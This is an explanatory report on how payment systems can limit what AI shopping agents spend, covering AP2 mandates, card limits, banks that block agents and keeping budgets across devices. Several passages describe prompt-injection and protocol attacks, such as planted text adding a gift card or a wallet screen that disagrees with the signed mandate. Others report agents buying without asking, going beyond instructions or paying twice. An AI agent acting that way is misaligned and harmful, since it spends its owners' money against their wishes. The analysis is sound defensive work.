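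The opposite mistake is worse. A wallet might write a $200 budget as 20000 because it uses cents everywhere else. If the company that enforces the budget follows AP2's example and reads the number as dollars, the family's limit becomes $20,000. The approval screen would still show $200, because the wallet that wrote the number also displays it. Every signature would be valid, and nobody would notice the error until the agent overspent.

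This is easy to fix by requiring cents everywhere and rejecting any amount with a decimal point. The decimal check alone wouldn't catch the $20,000 budget, so companies would also need to test their software against each other's with known amounts.

### Who vouches for the owner's approval

Before relying on a signature, the shop and the credential provider need a reason to believe that the key is used to sign only after a person has read and agreed to the conditions. AP2 supports two sources of that trust.

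A **user credential** is a digital credential that an issuer, such as a bank, gives the user in advance. The user keeps it in a wallet. The shop and credential provider trust the issuer, which vouches that the wallet creates mandates only with the user's consent. AP2's example uses a payment card credential in a format from EMVCo, a standards body for card payments. The wallet reveals only the last four digits, the card network and an identifier.

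With a **trusted agent provider**, the company that supplies the agent shows the conditions in its own app and signs the mandate with its own key. This is quicker to start because nobody has to issue a credential first, but every shop and credential provider has to decide which companies to trust. The shoe example follows this model, since its key is labelled "agent-provider-key-1".

The user credential suits an agent that people run themselves. Suppose OpenClaw runs on the family's home computer and a parent's bank has put a credential in the wallet on their phone. OpenClaw creates its own signing key, drafts the conditions for a coffee order and sends them to the phone. The parent reads them and approves them with a fingerprint, and the wallet signs a mandate that contains OpenClaw's public key. The grocer can check the whole chain without knowing who wrote OpenClaw or how well it works.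 One credential can authorise many agents.

The trusted-provider model may exclude the same agent. OpenClaw's developers publish software, but they don't supervise each owner's approvals or sign for them. The owner could create a provider key, but it wouldn't be on any shop's list. Shops would also have a good reason to leave it off, because AP2 requires that the agent can't reach the provider's key or use it without the trusted surface. On an ordinary home computer, the agent might be able to do both.

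The user credential is also better evidence if a family says it never approved an order. A trusted provider's signature is a company vouching for its own product, whereas the bank or phone maker that supplies the user's wallet has less to gain from the agent's sale.

In AP2's example of a request to a wallet, the agent sends the text for the confirmation screen separately from the mandates to be signed. Both describe the same $150 rabbit, but a hostile agent could send text for a $16 purchase with a mandate for $66. A wallet that didn't check for a mismatch would show the user $16 and sign the mandate for $66. AP2 requires the trusted surface to show the contents of the mandate, so the safest wallet would build the screen from the mandate and ignore the agent's text.

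Europe may be a good place to issue such credentials. *EUDI Wallet provides baseline target for standards to enable agentic commerce* (McConvey, 2026) reports that the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, and a European project called WE BUILD see the EU's digital identity wallets as part of the foundation for trust in agents. AP2 also mentions a simpler future option, in which a shop directly trusts a user's passkey or hardware-backed key. This resembles letting customers register their own agent's key with the grocer.

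Neither source of trust obliges a shop to accept the agent. AP2 constrains agents without requiring them to be trustworthy, but it still lets shops insist on known agents. It also relies on a separate commerce protocol for catalogues and baskets. Google's preferred protocol is the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), where mandates apply only if both the shop and the agent's platform have declared support for them, according to UCP's *AP2 Mandates*. An OpenClaw owner would therefore need software that implements both protocols, as well as a wallet that issues mandates to unfamiliar agents.

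### Verifiable Intent and the work at FIDO

*Verifiable Intent*, a related specification that Mastercard developed with Google, is a draft (version 0.1) for a chain of signed layers showing that an agent stayed within what a person delegated to it. According to a draft submitted to the internet standards body IETF, it uses similar conditions, covering shops, items, payees, amounts, budgets and repeat purchases.

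Nishant Kaushik, FIDO's chief technology officer, describes AP2 as the layer that coordinates the parties and Verifiable Intent as the layer that supplies evidence. But AP2's mandates are already signed evidence, so the two overlap. Verifiable Intent mainly adds wider compatibility. It doesn't depend on AP2, and Mastercard designed it to work with different agent protocols, wallets and even other payment networks, so a bank could use the same kind of proof for an agent's purchase whether or not the shop had adopted AP2.

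Sources differ somewhat on whether Verifiable Intent prevents bad purchases or only helps settle disputes about them. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026), a paper on attacks against AP2, classes it as after-the-fact proof that helps in disputes but doesn't prevent bad purchases. But The Paypers' *Mastercard introduces Verifiable Intent co-developed with Google* reports that when the buyer is absent, it should give the shop enough information to decide whether to ask for confirmation before completing the sale. Both descriptions can be right, because the proof doesn't block a purchase by itself, but a shop or issuer that checks it before payment can refuse the purchase.

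Neither specification is a finished industry standard. Google and Mastercard contributed them to the FIDO Alliance, which announced the work on April 28, 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Google and Mastercard Contribute Agentic Commerce Standards to FIDO Alliance*. Members from Mastercard and Visa chair the payments group, according to FIDO's announcement. A second group, chaired by members from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI, is working on how people authenticate agents and delegate authority to them.

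FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* describes AP2 and Verifiable Intent as a foundation that the payments group will evaluate and develop further. A shop that builds for version 0.2 today may therefore have to change its software later. FIDO could also use the process to settle the units. For people who run their own agents, the most important question is whether FIDO keeps the user credential as a full alternative. The large companies involved could more easily agree to trust one another's keys instead.

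### What a valid mandate leaves open

AP2's documentation is inconsistent about how much protection a mandate provides. Its FAQ suggests that signed proof of intent addresses the risk of an agent inventing details and making an incorrect purchase. According to its threat model, however, planted text may still lead the agent to a bad product, and the owner's conditions will only limit the damage.

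*Whispers of Wealth* (2026) found that version 0.1 of AP2 gave strong guarantees about what the agent executes but did not constrain how it decides. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, 2026) reached much the same conclusion about version 0.2 after modelling eleven attack surfaces and eighteen attacker capabilities. If, before anyone signs, someone manipulates the information the agent uses, valid signatures don't ensure that the purchase reflects what the user wanted.

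The agent's choice of $24 dishwasher tablets over an equally good $17 box passes every check if the mandate allows either product for up to $30. The shop's signature proves that it offered the $24 box at that price, and the agent's signature proves that the agent accepted. No signature covers the $17 box, because the mandate doesn't record the alternatives.

Owners could tighten the conditions, but they are approving a draft that the agent wrote. If the model misread "two of the usual coffee", it would put the one-kilogram bag in the mandate, and the order would pass the grocer's check because it matched what the family had signed. Only the owner could catch the mistake, by reading the approval screen.

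That reading could easily fail in the shoe example, where the product title in the mandate is "SuperShoe Limited Edition Gold". The size, women's 9, appears only in the product's long identifier and in the fuller title that the shop adds at checkout. If the approval screen shows titles without identifiers, a user who wears a size 7 could not notice the mistake. A coffee title that leaves out the weight would cause the same problem.

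More signatures won't stop planted text from changing what an agent understands. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* discusses one proposed addition, ZTRV, which uses single-use numbers to bind a mandate to the circumstances in which the agent is running and adds only about 3.8 milliseconds. ZTRV's developers leave the problem of planted text open, because checks on execution can't detect it.

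A mandate also can't account for facts that nobody wrote into it. The vegetables that arrive while the family is on holiday still meet every condition about shop, item and price. A short expiry helps, and AP2 recommends that open mandates last no longer than the task requires, but a standing grocery order needs a long expiry. The IETF draft proposes basic rules for another type of condition, about the agent's environment instead of the transaction. A condition that someone is at home might fit there, if shops and wallet providers agree on who can attest to it.

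Narrow conditions still limit the harm a compromised agent can do. If the mandate allows one pair of shoes from one shop for $200 within an hour, even a completely compromised agent can't spend the money on much else. If it allows any purchase from the grocer up to $80, the agent could at worst spend the full $80 on anything the grocer sells.

### If someone could forge the signatures

All of this assumes that nobody can create a valid signature without the key. AP2's examples use ES256, a common signature method based on elliptic curves. Unlike newer post-quantum methods, it wasn't designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers.

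If an attacker found a way to forge ES256 signatures, they could write a mandate for any amount, and the shop and credential provider would accept it. The protected chip in the owner's phone wouldn't help, because a forger doesn't need the key inside it. The attacker could also backdate a forged mandate, so old records would be weaker evidence unless other parties had kept copies from the time.

Each AP2 mandate identifies its signature method, so developers can replace ES256 without redesigning the roles or conditions. The replacement has to preserve some privacy as well as security. ES256 signatures contain random data, which prevents a company that sees only the hash of a basket from testing guesses about its contents. If the new method lacks random data, AP2 requires developers to add it separately.

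Replacing the signing method everywhere would take longer, because wallets, shops, processors and card networks all have to accept the new signatures, and the protected chips in some older phones may be unable to produce them. In the meantime, the family's budget would be safer if the card issuer also capped the agent's spending, because the issuer can check each payment against its own records whether or not the mandate is genuine.

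## What can banks, card networks and wallets enforce?

A card issuer can refuse a payment even if an attacker controls the agent, the home computer and the phone, so a spending limit at the issuer is the hardest one for an agent to break. But the issuer decides within seconds and usually knows only the price of an order and the name of the shop, not what the family is buying.

### One payment from shop to bank

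Suppose the agent types a card number into the grocer's checkout page and submits the $64 coffee order. The purchase can fail at any of these stages:

1. The grocer's firewall may block the agent, or its fraud software may reject the order.
2. The grocer's payment processor receives the card details and requests approval. It can refuse if, for example, the payment token belongs to a different shop.
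3. The card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, passes the request to the issuer. If the request contains one of the network's own tokens, the network checks the token and finds the real card behind it.
4. The issuer checks that the card is active, that the account has enough money or credit, and that the payment fits any limits on the card. It also estimates the risk of fraud, then approves or declines.
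5. The grocer can still cancel the order after the issuer approves it.

The information a card issuer receives about a purchase includes the amount, the shop's name and a four-digit code for the type of shop. The code doesn't identify the items bought. Supermarkets have the code 5411, so a $50 gift card bought at one looks the same to the issuer as $50 of vegetables.

An approval only reserves the money. The grocer collects it later, often after packing the order, and the total may have changed by then. If a substitution raises a $79 order to $82, the grocer may need a new approval, which a card with an $80 limit would refuse. A restaurant tip added after approval, however, can push the final charge slightly above the limit.

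### Tokens and cards with built-in limits

A family can give the agent a virtual card instead of its main card number. A virtual card is a separate number that draws on the same account or on a prepaid balance, and the family can cancel it without replacing the main card. A payment token can work similarly, though a card network or payment processor may create it instead of the bank. Depending on the provider, either can have limits like these.

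| Limit | What it would stop | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| $80 per payment | A $300 basket | Five $60 baskets in a week |
| One grocer | A payment to an unfamiliar website | A gift card from that grocer |
| Grocery shops only | A pair of headphones from an electronics shop | The same coffee at twice the price from another grocer |
| $200 a month | The sixth $38 box of nappies | The first five boxes |
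| One use | A repeat order with the same token | A repeat order with a new token |
| One hour | A thief using the token the next day | A wrong order within the hour |

OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec* shows how a payment token gets its spending limit. OpenAI published it for an earlier ChatGPT checkout that it shelved in 2026. According to OpenAI's *Key concepts*, when the user chose a product, OpenAI sent the shop's payment processor a one-time request with a maximum charge and an expiry time. The processor returned a token, which OpenAI passed to the shop. Braintree, a processor owned by PayPal, also checks which shop the token is for before issuing it.

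A processor can limit only the payments it handles, whereas an issuer can limit every payment made with a particular card, so the issuer is better placed to enforce a monthly budget. Single-use tokens are awkward for groceries because a shop that sends an order in two parcels may charge for each one separately. They are better for a single purchase from an unfamiliar website.

A virtual card is probably the simplest protection available to someone who runs OpenClaw. The owner needs only a bank that offers such cards and allows agents to use them. The grocer doesn't have to support mandates, and nobody has to vet the agent. Cross reports that in October 2026 FIS became the first major payment processor to argue publicly for virtual cards designed for agents, with spending limits, lists of approved shops and automatic expiry.

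Stripe, a payments company, uses a one-time virtual card for agents' purchases, but shops say that this counts as a commercial card and costs them more to accept, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026). A grocer with thin margins might therefore prefer that agents pay some other way.

### What the card networks are adding

Visa and Mastercard announced payment services for agents in April 2025, called Visa Intelligent Commerce and Mastercard Agent Pay. Each gives approved agents a token in place of the customer's card number. Visa says its guardrails will include spending limits, required approvals and approved shops (Fortune, 2026). Visa's Jack Forestell said disputes would depend on the usual questions of whether the customer intended to buy and whether the shop processed the purchase correctly.

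A valid token doesn't help if the shop's website blocks the agent before anyone contacts the bank. Mastercard's *Level 3 Agentic Commerce*, a guide for developers, warns that agents on ordinary shopping pages run into CAPTCHAs, request limits and other defences against bots. It recommends a checkout that software can use directly, similar to Walmart's Agent Gateway.

EMVCo, the standards body for card payments, is working on a way to tell banks what a customer authorised. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) describes a proposal called Intent Services, which would let companies involved in a payment register what the customer authorised and look it up before, during or after the purchase. The bank that issued the card could then learn that the family had asked for coffee.

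That wouldn't be enough to catch the $50 gift card that planted text added to a $16 coffee order. The issuer would know the request but would see only a $66 payment to a grocer. Someone also has to compare the request with the basket, and the shop is better placed to do this because it already has the basket.

EMVCo may also develop ways to identify agents and a marker showing that an agent took part in a payment. With the marker, an issuer could set a lower limit for a family's agents than for the family's own shopping on the same card. But a self-run agent that types in a saved card number wouldn't send the marker, so the issuer would apply the higher limit.

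### ChatGPT Wallet

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet on November 13, 2026, with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. It works through dots, OpenAI's always-on agents, which have their own browser and computer in the cloud. At launch it was open only to adults in the US who paid for ChatGPT Pro.

*OpenAI, 에이전트가 실제 카드번호 없이 결제하는 ChatGPT Wallet 출시* (Park, 2026) summarises ChatGPT Wallet's terms and help page and describes a purchase shown in OpenAI's demonstration video. A user asks for a gift and gives a budget of about $100. The agent suggests a $59.97 set of herbs and prepares the order on the shop's website. The user then sees the shop, the item, the delivery details, the card and the final total of $66.30, and approves with a face or fingerprint scan. The card network creates a token only after this approval, and the agent enters it at the shop's ordinary checkout.

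The approval covers only what was on that screen. If an important detail changes before payment, such as the price or the delivery address, the agent has to ask again. This should prevent an agent from getting approval for one basket and buying another, provided OpenAI's software detects the change. Asking again doesn't help a user who approves the wrong size of coffee without noticing.

The shop remains the seller and deals with cancellations and refunds, while the card issuer handles disputes. In *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), OpenAI promises that users keep their existing protections for "eligible disputes". Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026) gives a defective item as an example. It is harder to say whether a working item that the agent should never have chosen would qualify.

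The Wallet doesn't yet let users set a spending limit and let the agent make purchases within it, although OpenAI plans to add this. Families can't easily add a limit of their own, because the Wallet doesn't accept virtual cards or debit cards. A parent who wants to cap the agent at $200 a month would have to find a credit card with a low limit. OpenClaw owners can't use the Wallet unless they switch to OpenAI's agent.

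### Banks that turn agents away

JPMorgan Chase has blocked two ways customers let agents spend. Hong (2026) reports in *'You don't want rogue agents'* that chief executive Jamie Dimon announced in October that outside agents could not log in to customers' accounts, calling such access too risky for clients and the bank. By mid-November, JPMorgan was also blocking agents from shopping with credit card numbers that customers had given them, according to PYMNTS, which cites The Wall Street Journal.

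Chase credit cards work in ChatGPT Wallet once the customer approves the connection in Chase's own app. In December, JPMorgan was in talks with technology companies about letting their agents use its cards, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Talks With LLMs to Embed Cards in AI Agents* (2026). JPMorgan seems to object mainly to agents holding passwords and card numbers, and less to their making payments.

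Bank of America, Citi and Charles Schwab also stop outside agents from moving customers' money, and Radar Digital's *U.S. banks block AI agents in customer accounts* (2026) also lists Morgan Stanley. Cross reports that these banks still allow agents read-only access, and that Schwab blocks a double-digit number of unauthorised login attempts by agents each week, not counting any it fails to detect.

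The banks give much the same reason, which is security. Customers have been sharing their passwords with agents, and a password can give an agent far more power than it needs to make a small purchase. EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026) cites an Axios report that some agents appeared to exceed their customers' instructions, though Reuters couldn't immediately verify it. *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams* (Revell, 2026) reports that a coalition of global banks had already warned in September that shopping agents could expose card details and weaken payment security.

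Several of these banks are more permissive about cards than about accounts. Agents already shop with cards from Bank of America, Capital One and Citi. One likely reason is that disputing a card payment is easier than recovering a transfer.

There is a strong security argument against sharing card numbers, because a thief can use them at thousands of shops. Hong describes a Cloud Security Alliance note about criminals who allegedly used three open-source AI agents to break into at least 27 organisations and stole over 600,000 card records from two of them. Tokens that each worked at only one shop would have been worth much less to the thieves.

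JPMorgan's security concerns are an argument for replacing card numbers with restricted ones, but its exceptions so far favour large companies' agents. A Chase customer who runs OpenClaw can't give it a card number or connect it to ChatGPT Wallet. The customer's best option is probably a virtual card from another company. JPMorgan could address most of its concerns by letting any customer use the Chase app to create a capped card for an agent, whoever wrote the agent's software.

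The block may also be harder to apply to self-run agents than to commercial ones. A bank can learn to recognise a service that sends thousands of orders from its own servers, but an agent in the owner's browser can pass for the owner. Customers who openly use a well-known agent could therefore have payments declined more often than those who quietly run one at home.

Since August, customers of Scalable Capital, a German bank, have been able to use ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to analyse their investments and prepare trades. Customers have to approve each trade, and the assistants can't make payments or withdraw money.

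### A limit the agent can't change

Suppose a family gives OpenClaw a virtual card that works only at their usual grocer and only up to $200 a month. An attacker takes over the home computer, rewrites the agent's instructions and starts ordering groceries to another address. The bank declines any payment that would take the month's total above $200, even if it doesn't know about the attack. It would do the same if a faulty model update or an outdated shopping list caused the overspending.

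A hard cap belongs in the payment system because the card issuer can enforce it even if the model ignores a limit in the agent's memory or someone changes the software that sets a limit on the home computer. The family can also quickly stop new purchases by freezing the virtual card, which leaves the parents' own cards working.

The cap, like a spending checker on the phone, fails if the agent can use another card saved in the browser. It also fails if the agent can log in to the bank and raise the limit, so the banks' rule against agents accessing accounts incidentally helps families that set a cap. Changing the limit should require a fingerprint or passcode on the parent's phone.

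Even a cap that works perfectly can allow a bigger loss than the family expects. If the month's $200 budget resets at midnight, an attacker could spend $200 on the 31st and another $200 on the 1st. A limit over a shorter period, such as $50 a week, would reduce the loss over those two days to $100 at most, but it would also stop the family from doing a $64 shop.

### Within the limit, against the purpose

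A spending cap checks only the amount, and many bad purchases are for ordinary amounts. Denton's *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* mentions a Washington Post journalist whose OpenAI agent, Operator, bought a dozen eggs for $31, including a $3 priority fee and a $3 tip, without asking first. A card limited to groceries and $80 per payment would probably have approved the purchase.

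Wagman imagines an agent that plans a family holiday on a $5,000 budget. It books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach, then accepts an offer from the airline's own agent that removes the checked bags. If the family had given the agent a card limited to travel purchases and $5,000 in total, the bank would still have approved every payment, and every business would have delivered what the agent ordered.

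An agent can also break an instruction by paying less. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026) gives the example of a company that approves a renewal with a named supplier. If the agent accepts a cheaper quote from another supplier, the payment is within the card's limit but outside the approval. A list of permitted suppliers on the card would catch this, but no card setting would let the bank check whether an agent had booked travel for the weekend a family wanted.

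### Should finance be used to govern agents?

Denton works in payments operations at the Bank of England and was writing on Bank Underground, a blog where the Bank's staff give their own views. He goes beyond limits that families choose for themselves, arguing that governments could use the financial system to control AI agents in general, including those whose owners would rather avoid control.

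Denton starts from existing proposals to govern AI through computing power. Advanced chips suit this purpose because they have few suppliers, and governments can detect them, count them and deny access to them. But chip controls mainly affect training, and a model can become much more capable afterwards when somebody gives it new tools. Denton considers money one of the most important of these tools. An agent that can pay could hire people, buy more computing power or advertise.

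He argues that finance has the same useful features as chips. Most payments pass through a few banks and networks, which can observe and block them. Governments already rely on this to enforce sanctions and money-laundering rules, which are useful even though some people evade them. Withdrawing an agent's access to payments could then work as an off switch for software that has no single machine to unplug.

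Denton suggests five controls. Agents' wallets could require registration. Banks could control more tightly how software connects to their systems. Wallets could have caps or restrictions on what the money can be spent on, and someone could review unusual payments. Authorities could prepare to cut agents off in a high-risk situation. People would keep their present freedom over their own money, and regulators could relax the rules if fears about agents proved exaggerated.

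The case for relying on banks, card networks and wallets is strongest for blocking agents and weaker for detecting them. JPMorgan has already shown that a bank can shut out a whole class of agents within weeks, without a new law. But separate rules for people and agents require the system to tell them apart, and owners could largely avoid the restrictions by not registering their agents.

Registration could also exclude people who have done nothing wrong. Someone who relies on a self-run agent because they can't use a touchscreen would need a bank willing to register software that no company guarantees. Banks have little to gain from registering one customer's home-made agent and might refuse. A fair version of Denton's plan would need a way for individuals to register, perhaps with a low spending cap in place of a company's guarantee.

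Restricting payments by purpose raises a different problem, privacy. A bank can enforce a $200 cap with the information it already has. To check for itself that a payment served the customer's purpose, it would also need the basket's contents and the customer's instruction, which could be sensitive, such as "order the pregnancy test I looked at yesterday". EMVCo's proposal could make such information available to more companies, but the Agent Payments Protocol keeps the basket's contents from the wallet. The bank could instead rely on a yes or no from whoever compares the basket with the instruction.

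Flagging unusual payments for review would produce many false alarms, because bad payments are probably rare. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 agent payments are bad, and a bank's system flags 90% of the bad ones and 2% of the good ones. It would flag 90 bad payments and 1,998 good ones, so about 96% of the flags would be mistakes. If the system declined every flagged payment, nearly 2,000 legitimate orders would fail.

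False declines are already a concern at ordinary shops. In *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number*, Pogorelec (2026) reports that OpenAI warns fraud systems may flag its agents' legitimate purchases, leading to declines or cancellations. OpenAI is working with fraud-detection companies and payment processors to reduce this. A wrongly declined agent may try another card or shop, so a decline should be sent to the owner with a reason instead of being left to the agent to resolve.

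Strict rules on cards would push some agents towards other ways to pay. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the payments company MoonPay was launching PayBox, a wallet that people can connect to Claude or ChatGPT for shopping and travel. Agents can also use stablecoin wallets, which hold digital money outside a bank account. Denton replies that most useful goods and services still require ordinary money, so authorities could watch the exchanges where people convert between stablecoins and ordinary money. He also expects even decentralised networks to come to depend on a few large companies.

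A cryptocurrency exchange might notice an agent moving enough money to rent a data centre. It is less likely to notice household spending, where a few hundred dollars could last months. Many agents could also get past a spending cap without cryptocurrency, because families often have several cards and each issuer counts only the payments made on its own cards.

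## Who keeps the running total across devices?

To hold a family to one budget, someone has to keep an up-to-date record of what all its agents have already spent. A card issuer that counts only its own cards can't enforce that budget, and neither can a device that counts only its own orders. A cap on each purchase doesn't require this record, because checking it takes only the price.

### A cap needs no memory

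Suppose an agent may spend up to $5 per purchase, and a fault makes it buy the same $5 item every minute. Every payment is within the cap, but after eight hours the agent has made 480 payments and spent $2,400. A $200 limit on total spending would have stopped it after 40 minutes.

Both controls appear in software as a dollar figure attached to an agent, so developers can mistake one for the other. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, give the example of AIP, a protocol for agents' identities and permissions. AIP passes a dollar ceiling from one agent to any helper agents, but the ceiling applies to each grant of permission separately, so whoever runs the agents has to add up the spending.

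Telling a model its budget isn't a reliable substitute for enforcing it. *Agent Contracts* (2026) separates soft enforcement, in which a prompt tells the model how much remains, from hard enforcement, in which code checks the total between actions and stops the agent at the limit. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (2026) tested both on coding agents, with budgets in tokens instead of dollars. An enforced cap cut the tokens used per solved task from 13,720 to 1,179, but the share of tasks solved fell by 20 percentage points. With the cap in place, telling the agents their budget worked no better than adding a sentence with no useful content.

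Models can do well at buying within a budget when one agent makes all the purchases. In *Agent Money Benchmark*, Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026) gave 12 models a wallet and 80 small payment tasks. On the 27 tasks that mainly tested buying data within a budget, the models succeeded in 304 of 324 runs. But each agent could look up all its own purchases. In a home with several devices, a kitchen speaker may have no record of an order placed from the phone.

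A hard spending limit can also turn out not to be enforced. An early version of *Concordat* (2026), a software library for agents, accepted a dollar budget but let agents continue after they had used it up. *Bounded Loops* (2026) reports a defect in its developers' own spending controls that nobody could have found by inspecting the settings. It suggests asking which test would fail if someone deleted the enforcement code. A family can run a similar check by setting a $10 budget and trying to place a $12 order.

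### One budget, three devices

Suppose the household's phone, watch and speaker each store a copy of the $200 monthly budget and subtract only their own orders. Each can spend $200, so the family can spend $600. Synchronising the copies helps only while the devices are connected. If all three show $150 spent when they lose contact, each can spend another $50, and the total can reach $300.

Synchronising can even hide the overspending. Suppose $50 is left, and the phone spends $40 while the speaker spends $45. The phone saves a balance of $10 and the speaker saves one of $5. If the system keeps whichever figure arrived last, the family may see a plausible balance of $5 when they are $35 over budget. Zhu and Wang warn about merging records this way.

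A fixed split is safer. The phone could have $100, the watch $60 and the speaker $40, which add up to $200. But the phone would have to refuse a $120 order on the first of the month, before the family has spent anything.

One online counter avoids both problems, as long as it sets money aside before each order goes out. The devices can then spend the full $200 between them, but no more, in orders of any size and from any device. A device that can't reach the counter has to refuse every purchase.

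The family could soften this by giving each device $20 to spend while offline. The three allowances add up to $60, so the online counter would have to start at $140 to keep the total at $200. If it still started at $200, the family could spend $260.

In the table, *B* is the budget, *n* is the number of devices, and *a*₁ to *a*ₙ are their offline allowances.

| Arrangement | Most the family can spend | In this household | Main cost |
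|---|---|---|---|
| Independent copies | *n* × *B* | $600 | The budget doesn't hold |
| Fixed split | *B* | $200 | A device refuses any order above its share |
| One online counter | *B* | $200 | No purchases without a connection |
| Online counter, with allowances added on top | *B* + *a*₁ + … + *a*ₙ | $260 | The family may overspend by the sum of the allowances |
| Online counter, with allowances deducted first | *B* | $200 | Less money is available online |

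Zhu and Wang prove that two disconnected devices can't both be allowed to spend the same last dollar without the risk that both will, so better software can't remove the trade-off. Suppose a phone and a speaker must each approve a purchase whenever its own record shows a dollar left. While they are disconnected, neither can detect whether the other has also received a request. If both receive one, both approve it and the dollar is spent twice. The only safe way to let a device spend offline is to assign it money that no other device can use.

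### Shares that can move

Database researchers worked on this problem long before AI agents. *Conflict-free Replicated Data Types (CRDTs)* (2018) traces the idea of dividing a limited resource among computers, known as escrow, to work by O'Neil in 1986. Balegas, Serra and colleagues (2015), in *Extending Eventually Consistent Cloud Databases for Enforcing Numeric Invariants*, developed it into the bounded counter, which lets computers transfer unused shares directly to one another. For a household budget, the calculation would be:

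what a device may spend = its first share + transfers received − transfers sent − its own spending

If the watch transfers $20 to the phone, the phone can place the $120 order and the watch has $40 left. The watch records the transfer first, so the two devices never both count the same $20 as available. Each device changes only its own entries, and those entries can only increase. When two devices reconnect, they can therefore merge their records by keeping the larger figure for each entry. A device's records may not yet include money it has received, so it may reject an order unnecessarily, but they won't show more than it can spend.

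The same method works for larger budgets and for digital money. *Just-Right Consistency* (2018) gives the example of a health system whose sites each buy supplies from their own share of a common budget. *Stingray* (2025) treats a blockchain account's balance as a bounded counter, so the network can finalise payments without first agreeing on their order.

The bounded counter protects against lost connections and crashes, but not against a device that reports false figures. Balegas and colleagues assume that a device that crashes either stays off or recovers with its stored data intact. A phone restored from yesterday's backup breaks that assumption, because it could regain money it spent today, at least until it reconnects. An attacker who controls a home computer could edit that computer's share of the spending limit.

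A similar weak point exists within a single program. *Token Budgets* (2026), which catalogues 63 cases of agents overrunning their budgets, describes a budget that code can split but not copy. Code that tries to spend the same budget twice won't compile, but any part of the program with permission to create budgets can still create a new one.

Designers of offline electronic cash faced a deliberate form of this problem, because anyone can copy a digital coin and try to spend it twice. One solution is to keep the money in a tamper-resistant card that blocks double spending. The other is to identify the cheat later. In 1988, the cryptographers David Chaum, Amos Fiat and Moni Naor designed coins that keep an honest payer anonymous but reveal the identity of anyone who spends the same coin twice. This may deter people who expect to be punished, but it does much less to protect a family from a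 faulty agent or a stolen phone, because the identity revealed is the family's own.

Offline spending probably matters less for shopping agents than this literature might suggest, because a speaker that can reach an online grocer can normally reach the card issuer too. It matters more when a watch pays at a shop's till without a connection, or when the family keeps the total on a home computer that is switched off.

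### Four places to keep the total

| Keeper | What it can count | Without a connection | Who could change the total or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A protected chip | Payments that this chip signs | Works, within the device's share | Whoever can authorise a new share, or break into the chip |
| The agent's provider | Purchases by its own agent on every device | Needs offline allowances | The provider, or someone who takes over the account |
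| The issuer or wallet | Payments on its own cards, or those for which it releases tokens | Needs offline allowances | The issuer or wallet, or someone who takes over the account |
| A public ledger | Payments from one account on that ledger | Can't record a payment | Whoever holds the owner's key |

A phone's protected chip would need its own small program to keep count. The program would read each amount, add it to a total that nobody can lower, and stop signing once the device reaches its share. Many chip payment cards already count their offline payments and require online approval once they reach the issuer's limit. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) describes a similar approach to computing power, in which a chip can check a signed licence that sets a budget and an expiry date without contacting anyone. The three chips would still need to divide the $200 between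 them.

The agent's provider can best see what one agent spends across several devices. But Google, for example, couldn't count what an OpenClaw agent or a parent spends at the same grocer, and a self-run agent has no provider to keep a total.

The card issuer is usually the best party to keep the running total for a family that runs its own agents, because the agents can't change the issuer's records. If the family gives every agent the same virtual card, the issuer can add up all their payments without knowing which device placed each order. A wallet could do the same across several cards, provided the agents can't pay without it.

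### Allowances on a public ledger

A public ledger can keep the total without a bank, and agents already use one to buy data and online services. The x402 protocol, which the cryptocurrency company Coinbase released in May 2025, takes its name from a web status code that means "Payment Required". Li, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol*, describe the process with an agent that wants a weather report:

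1. The agent requests the report, and the server replies with code 402 and a price, such as one cent in USDC, a digital currency tied to the dollar.
2. The agent signs a payment for that amount and repeats the request with the payment attached.
3. The server passes the payment to a facilitator, a service that checks it and submits it to the blockchain.
4. The server sends the report.

These messages specify the amount, recipient and expiry time of one payment, with no field for a budget. The running total has to come from the agent's software or from the account that pays.

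A smart-contract account can keep the running total because its rules are a program that the blockchain's computers run. The family could put money in such an account and set a rule that its agents may withdraw up to $200 in total each month. The phone, watch and speaker could each have its own key. The blockchain puts their payments in order, so the program always has the current total and can reject a payment that would exceed the allowance. Ethereum's ERC-20 standard for digital tokens offers a simpler allowance, which falls with each withdrawal but doesn't renew every month.

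The simplest way to cap an agent's spending at $200 across devices is to put only $200 in its wallet, as long as nothing refills it automatically. This cap doesn't cover payments from a second wallet or a saved card.

A stolen key is a bigger risk than a stolen bank card, partly because the family has no issuer to call. A thief who copies an agent's key can spend whatever remains of the allowance, while one who copies the owner's key may be able to raise the allowance or empty the account.

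The ledger also doesn't reverse a payment when the seller delivers nothing. In one of Li and colleagues' attacks on x402, an observer submitted the agent's signed payment before the facilitator could. On a test network, the money left the agent's account, but the server still returned "Payment Required". An agent might then pay again.

Chen and colleagues found that when a simulated seller demanded a second payment for data an agent had already bought, agents paid again in 52 of 108 cases. Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine demands, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid all nine. The sums were small, often a tenth of a cent, and each model tried each task only once. Chen and colleagues also work for BlockRun, which operates the gateway they used to reach the models. Even so, the difference between two models from the same company is large. Checking receipts before paying would prevent repeat payments,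 whereas an allowance would stop them only once it ran out.

### How AP2 counts

AP2 mandates can include a budget. To check it, the party that receives the mandate uses a running total:

this payment + earlier payments under the mandate ≤ the budget

If it approves the payment, it must add the amount to the total. A second condition, recurrence, lets an agent reuse a mandate at a set frequency, such as daily, monthly or on demand, and can cap the number of purchases.

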